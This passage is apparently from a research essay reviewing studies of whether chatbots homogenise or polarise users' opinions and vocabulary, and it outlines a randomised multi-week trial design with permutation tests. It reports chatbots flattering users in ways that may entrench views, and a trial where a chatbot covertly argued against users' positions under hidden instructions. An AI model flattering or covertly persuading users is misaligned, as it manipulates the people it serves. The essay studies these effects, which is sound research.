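Some evidence suggests that chatbots instead draw people towards the middle. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026), Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how popular chatbots steer political conversations. All of them steered away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate views closer to those of experts. Even Grok, which on average steered towards the centre-right, would be a moderating influence on someone further to the right. The analysis does not show whether users changed their views as a result.

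*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the most direct test of whether opinions become more alike. It assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six widely used models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Most discussed a policy topic with the model, while a quarter discussed travel as a control. Everyone rated several proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

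The researchers compared the results with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the same proposals in small groups. The six models had very similar effects. The average shifts after talking to a chatbot resembled those in the polls, but participants' views moved closer together only in the polls.

| Change on a 0–10 scale | After a chatbot conversation | After a deliberative poll |
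|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, US political issues | +0.11 | −0.13 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.31 |

The rise in the standard deviation was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so the chatbots may not have caused it. Individual answers on the political questions moved by almost a full point on average, but there was no sign that the chatbots narrowed opinion. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that flattery may have prevented the convergence seen in the polls, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that people in the polls discussed the proposals with one another, while chatbot users talked only to a model.

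A chatbot's apparent party allegiance may matter as well as its opinions. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which Americans talked to chatbots that seemed to belong to their own party or the other one. Polarisation was lower when a chatbot from the user's own party disagreed with them or one from the other party agreed, so agreement can reduce hostility if it seems to come from an opponent. But the study measured people's feelings towards each party and how far apart they thought the parties were, and people can come to like their opponents more without changing their minds about any policy.

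### When both patterns could hold

The evidence suggests that short conversations with ordinary chatbots persuade users without making their views converge. The experiment by Hewitt and colleagues is the strongest evidence because it was large, randomised, and measured the spread of opinion directly. The evidence that flattery makes people's views more extreme is also fairly strong, but it comes from chatbots instructed to flatter. The evidence for convergence comes mostly from simulations, the direction in which chatbots steer conversations, and the ambiguous changes in WildChat.

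A chatbot could also exert a shared pull and a private one at the same time. Suppose it moves each of the six residents 20% of the way towards its own position of 7. It also flatters them, which moves each resident away from the midpoint of 5 in proportion to their current distance from it.

| Strength of flattery | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 1.73 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 2.16 |
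| 40% | 5.4 | 2.59 |

The average rises from 5 to 5.4 in every case, but the standard deviation can fall, stay at 2.16 or rise. An unchanged spread could therefore mean that the chatbot has neither effect, or that it has both and they cancel out.

The balance probably depends on how much the chatbot knows about the user. Someone who asks "What are the effects of traffic charges?" reveals no opinion for it to flatter and may receive much the same answer as everyone else, unlike someone who asks "Aren't traffic charges just a tax on the poor?" Opinions could therefore converge on obscure issues, where few people have a view to reveal, and diverge on familiar ones. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might flatter users even when they ask a neutral question. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation in which language models played the people. A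 neutral chatbot drew groups with extreme views towards the middle, but a chatbot personalised to each user had the strongest influence.

People could also converge on facts and still disagree about what to do. The UK's AI Security Institute found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues became better informed, by about as much as those who used search engines. If cyclists and motorists both learned how much a congestion charge reduces traffic, their factual beliefs would become more alike, but they might still disagree about whether the charge was worth the cost.

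Convergence also depends on whether people with different views keep using the same chatbots. If Democrats and Republicans came to distrust the chatbots the other party uses, as the experiment on perceived bias suggests they might, members of each party could converge on the views of their own chatbot while the gap between the parties grew. Developers competing for users also have a reason to offer the flattering chatbots people prefer, which could have a similar effect. Experiments that assign people to a chatbot for a single conversation can't capture either process.

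## Designing a study that could answer the question

A trial lasting several weeks could combine the random assignment of the short experiments with something closer to ordinary use. It would have three arms, or groups of people who receive the same treatment, and would run in this order:

1. Recruit people who don't know one another. Record how they speak and write without a chatbot on set questions, and ask for their opinions on a range of issues.
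2. Randomly assign each person to use only model A, only model B, or no model for about eight weeks.
3. Repeat the recordings and opinion questions a few days after the last conversation, when people have had time to stop echoing it.
4. Compare how similar people are within each arm and across the arms.

Each part of this design has a precedent. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) collected unaided writing after AI use. The researchers gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study a technical subject and write an essay on it, and randomly allowed some of them to use AI. A week later, everyone wrote another essay without AI. The researchers randomized the order in which each student answered the subject's two essay questions, so that a difference between the questions could not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Access to AI raised the average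 similarity between essays by only 0.003, from 0.788, and the effect was still near zero a week later. This is some evidence against a large lasting effect from one session, but not against an effect from months of use.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a trial of the right length. Participants first used a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight more weeks. One version had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. This version moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single, openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten people assigned to the version with hidden instructions never saw the policy mentioned.

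A trial that measures opinions should ask about subjects that people discuss with chatbots. On this platform, 4.5% of conversations concerned everyday money and work, and only 0.04% concerned abortion. Vocabulary is easier to study in this respect because every answer exposes the user to the model's word choices.

Researchers have also randomly assigned people to different models, though only for single conversations. Hewitt and colleagues used six models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used four and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinions on the minimum wage about 1.6 times as far as Grok 4 did, so the choice of model can matter.

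### Users of rival models as communities

People who choose ChatGPT may differ from people who choose Claude in age, job or politics, so their vocabularies might have differed before they used either. Randomly assigning participants to one model or the other removes this problem, because any difference between the two groups' language at the start of the trial is due to chance. If the groups later use different words to answer the same questions, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the models caused it.

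The two arms are then artificial communities. Although their members have no ties to one another, lexical segregation between the arms has a clear meaning, and researchers can again use measures that require groups. The leave-out estimator should start near 0.5 and rise if using different models makes the two arms' language diverge, and log-odds ratios can identify the words that account for the difference. Before the trial begins, researchers could also list the words that each model uses unusually often, as Yakura and colleagues did for OpenAI's models, and then check whether users in each arm adopt their own model's words.

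Participants in both arms should use the same interface without knowing which company made their model, because people may react to a company's reputation. They should also use their models about equally often. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared personalised and ordinary chatbots over five days with 992 people, and found that several changes in how people saw and used the chatbot came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation.

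### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. They are average cosine similarities between two people's unaided answers to the same question.

| Pair of people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Both use B | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| One uses A, the other B | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Neither uses a model | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The non-users did not change, so nothing outside the trial seems to have made people more alike. Users of different models converged with one another by 0.03. This convergence is common to both models and might arise because developers train them on similar text. Users of A converged with one another by a further 0.03, and users of B by a further 0.02, so the part specific to each model averages 0.025.

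Lexical segregation and homogenisation have both increased. People now resemble users of their own model more than users of the other one, but even users of different models are more alike than they were. A researcher who measured only segregation would wrongly conclude that the two communities were drifting apart.

Competition between developers could remove the part of the similarity that is specific to each model, but not the part that the models have in common. If everyone used A, the average similarity across the population would be 0.46. If half used A and half used B, half of all pairs would share a model, and the average would be about 0.443. With many equally popular models like these two, it would approach 0.43.

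The trial should also compare users with non-users. If the similarity between a user of chatbot A and a non-user is 0.41, and the average similarity within those two groups is 0.43, then use of the chatbot has created a small division between them. The same comparisons work for opinions if the researcher measures the distance between two people's answers instead of the similarity of their wording.

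### Counting people instead of pairs

An arm of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, but each person belongs to 99 of them, so the pairs are not independent observations.

Treating pairs of people as independent, as Agarwal and colleagues did, can make a result look far more certain than it is. Suppose similarity has a standard deviation of 0.10 across pairs, and each person's average similarity to everyone else has a standard deviation of 0.04. If the 4,950 pairs among 100 people were independent, their average similarity would have a standard error of 0.0014. The true standard error is about 0.008, nearly six times as large.

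The shuffled-label test described earlier avoids the error. To test the model-specific part of 0.025, the researcher repeatedly reshuffles the 200 users of A and B into two new groups of 100 and checks how often that part is at least as large. The calculation is quick because, as *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) points out, the researcher needs to calculate the distances between pairs only once. Each reshuffle only changes which distances count as within a group.

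The researcher must reshuffle people, not the similarity scores between them. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) warns against reshuffling the scores because they are correlated. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) applied a test of the recommended kind to the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs, to see whether language models' medical values vary less than physicians' do. About 69% of 10,000 reshuffles produced a difference at least as large as the real one, so the test gave no evidence that the models' values vary less.

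Random assignment gives the test a firmer basis than in that comparison, since researchers can't assign people to be physicians. If the choice of model has no effect, each person would have produced the same text in either arm, so every reshuffle gives a result the original draw could have produced. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) calls this a randomisation test. The reshuffling has to follow the same procedure as the original draw, so researchers should reshuffle within age groups if they drew lots separately within each one, or reshuffle whole schools if they assigned whole schools.

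A very small trial cannot reach statistical significance, however strong the effect. With three users of A and three of B, there are only ten ways to split the six users into two groups of three, so the p-value can never fall below 0.1.

### Sample size, dropout and hidden exposure

With the same invented figures and 100 people per arm, the common convergence of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.01, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.05. Four times as many people would halve the standard error. The model-specific part is usually easier to measure because someone who writes conventionally resembles users of both models, so their influence largely cancels out.

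Real effects could be much smaller than 0.03. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of ordinary use had about a tenth of the effect of one persuasive conversation. Detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes about 100 times as many people. Large samples also reduce errors from small amounts of text, but collecting the same amount of text from each person matters just as much.

The no-model arm is the hardest to maintain. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or, as a control, one day. They offered $40 a week for abstaining. At that rate, keeping 1,000 people off AI for eight weeks would cost $320,000.

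By the end, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, perhaps partly because the bonus for abstaining was $80 for two weeks and under $6 for one day. Unequal dropout is a problem because the people who remain in each group may no longer be comparable, and reshuffling them doesn't fix this. A simple check is to recalculate the pre-trial similarities using only the people who finished. If these are 0.40 in one group and 0.38 in another, dropout has probably distorted the comparison.

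Of those in the two-week group who finished, 81% avoided AI completely. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT history, which covers use on all devices. For other chatbots on a phone, they had to rely on what people told them.

If a fifth of the non-users in the invented example secretly use A as much as the people assigned to it, the similarity among supposed non-users rises from 0.400 to 0.406, and the estimate of common convergence falls from 0.030 to 0.024. If instead a fifth of the people assigned to A never use it, the measured rise in similarity within that arm falls by almost a third, from 0.060 to 0.042, because each person who ignores the model affects every pair they belong to.

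Non-users also read AI-written web pages and emails, and talk to people who use chatbots. If this raised their similarity to 0.41, comparing users with non-users would give a common convergence of only 0.02. A rise among non-users would suggest this kind of indirect exposure, but it could also come from something unrelated, such as a widely discussed news story. The estimate of model-specific convergence doesn't depend on the non-users. The trial would therefore measure differences between models more reliably than their shared effect, although the shared effect matters more for homogenisation.

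Most participants will have used chatbots for years before the trial starts. Zhao and colleagues note that the shrinking number of non-users makes it harder to study first-time users. The no-model arm would therefore show what happens when people stop using chatbots, and if old habits last longer than eight weeks, the trial will underestimate the effect. Stopping might also change people's language because they talk to other people more. In Zhao's experiment, people who gave up AI for two weeks saw more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues the questions they would have put to a chatbot.

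### Staggered access

A cheaper approach is to study a tool that reaches some people before others. Change.org, a petition website, introduced an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada in October 2023 and in Australia eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the change in Australia from the change in the other countries, which removes trends that all four shared. Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 0.056 from a baseline of 0.240, while the vocabulary within petitions became more varied.

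This is some of the best evidence of convergence outside a laboratory, but it concerns text written with AI help. The researchers estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions in the countries that had it. Petitions also became about 49% longer, and some embedding models give longer texts higher similarity scores, so length could explain part of the rise. The main comparison relies on a single country without the tool, although adding New Zealand and India gave consistent results.

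Employers and schools could randomly choose which teams or classes get access to conversational AI first. An employer already holds its staff's emails and customer chats, so the text would be easy to collect. Contractor and Reyes cite research that found convergence among customer-support agents with an AI assistant. The comparison between teams would be weaker if staff used their own chatbots or picked up words from colleagues on other teams, and it would end once everyone had access. Employees may also find it hard to refuse when their employer asks to analyse their messages.

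### Outages, bans and updates

Outages cut off access to AI whether or not users want to stop using it. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a public register of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers since January 2025. It includes 709 disruptions relevant to software developers that lasted between one and 24 hours, with an average of under four hours. Wu used these to study trading software and found that, on the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of operators releasing new trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain fell to about two thirds of its usual level.

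A chatbot outage of a few hours won't change how people talk, but it could show where existing similarity comes from. If forum posts became more varied whenever a popular chatbot failed, the similarity would seem to come from text the chatbot supplied. If the posts stayed as alike as usual, people's own habits would be a more likely source. In a study that Wu cites, customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for months kept their faster pace when it went down, which hints at lasting habits. However, researchers usually can't see who switched to a rival service, and the heaviest users might wait to post until the outage ends.

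Bans last longer but are rare, and some people evade them. *Beyond Code*, a study of Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT in 2023, notes that its estimates average over people who did and did not evade the ban, which makes the effect look smaller. The problem is worse for measures based on pairs of people. If 30% of users evaded a ban, both people would lack access in only 49% of pairs. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) adds that other AI tools, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, remained available in Italy.

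When a company closes a chatbot, its users lose that model for good. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) lists disruptions to AI companions since November 2022, including shutdowns. Researchers could use the shutdowns to study whether people keep using a chatbot's phrases after it is gone, though people who have lost a companion may not write as they normally do.

Updates are more frequent and affect far more people. Yakura and colleagues found a fall in the use of "delve" on podcasts. It began at about the time GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 in the free version of ChatGPT, in May 2024, but publicity about the word could also explain it. Researchers could instead follow dozens of words that a model used more or less often after an update but that nobody was discussing. Users of rival models that did not change could serve as the comparison group. This requires knowing who uses which model, and many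 people now use several.

### Chat logs and who can see them

Donated chat logs record which model a person used, which words it produced, and when. They also contain the person's own messages, many of which were written without help, although people sometimes paste in text. With these logs, a researcher could test whether people pick up the words their own chatbot used most often with them, which is impossible with public posts alone.

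People who donate their conversations may differ from those who refuse. Of the 442 people who completed the follow-up survey by Zhao and colleagues, 326 agreed to share data on how much they used ChatGPT. Those 326 were about half of everyone who began the trial, and they were not asked to share what they had written. Fewer would presumably share whole conversations, which can include medical worries and details about friends who never agreed to take part.

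*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) asked people for their conversations with the companion chatbot Replika only at the end of the study, because they might have written differently if they had known someone would read them. People asked afterwards have had no chance to leave out anything private, so they need a real chance to refuse. Akbulut's team told participants the purpose of the study afterwards and let them have their data permanently deleted.

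Most measures of vocabulary need only word counts, so participants could run a program on their own computers and send just the counts. A rare surname or village name could still identify someone. Removing every word that only a few participants use would reduce the risk, but it would also remove some of the variety the study is meant to measure.

AI companies could analyse conversations themselves, without relying on donated ones. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers to examine over 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional use, without human review. A company could measure the diversity of its users' own messages in a similar way and publish monthly totals. It could also delay an update for randomly chosen users, which would provide the comparison group that outside researchers lack. But outsiders could not check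 the results without access to the data, and a company has an interest in finding that its product does not make people more alike.
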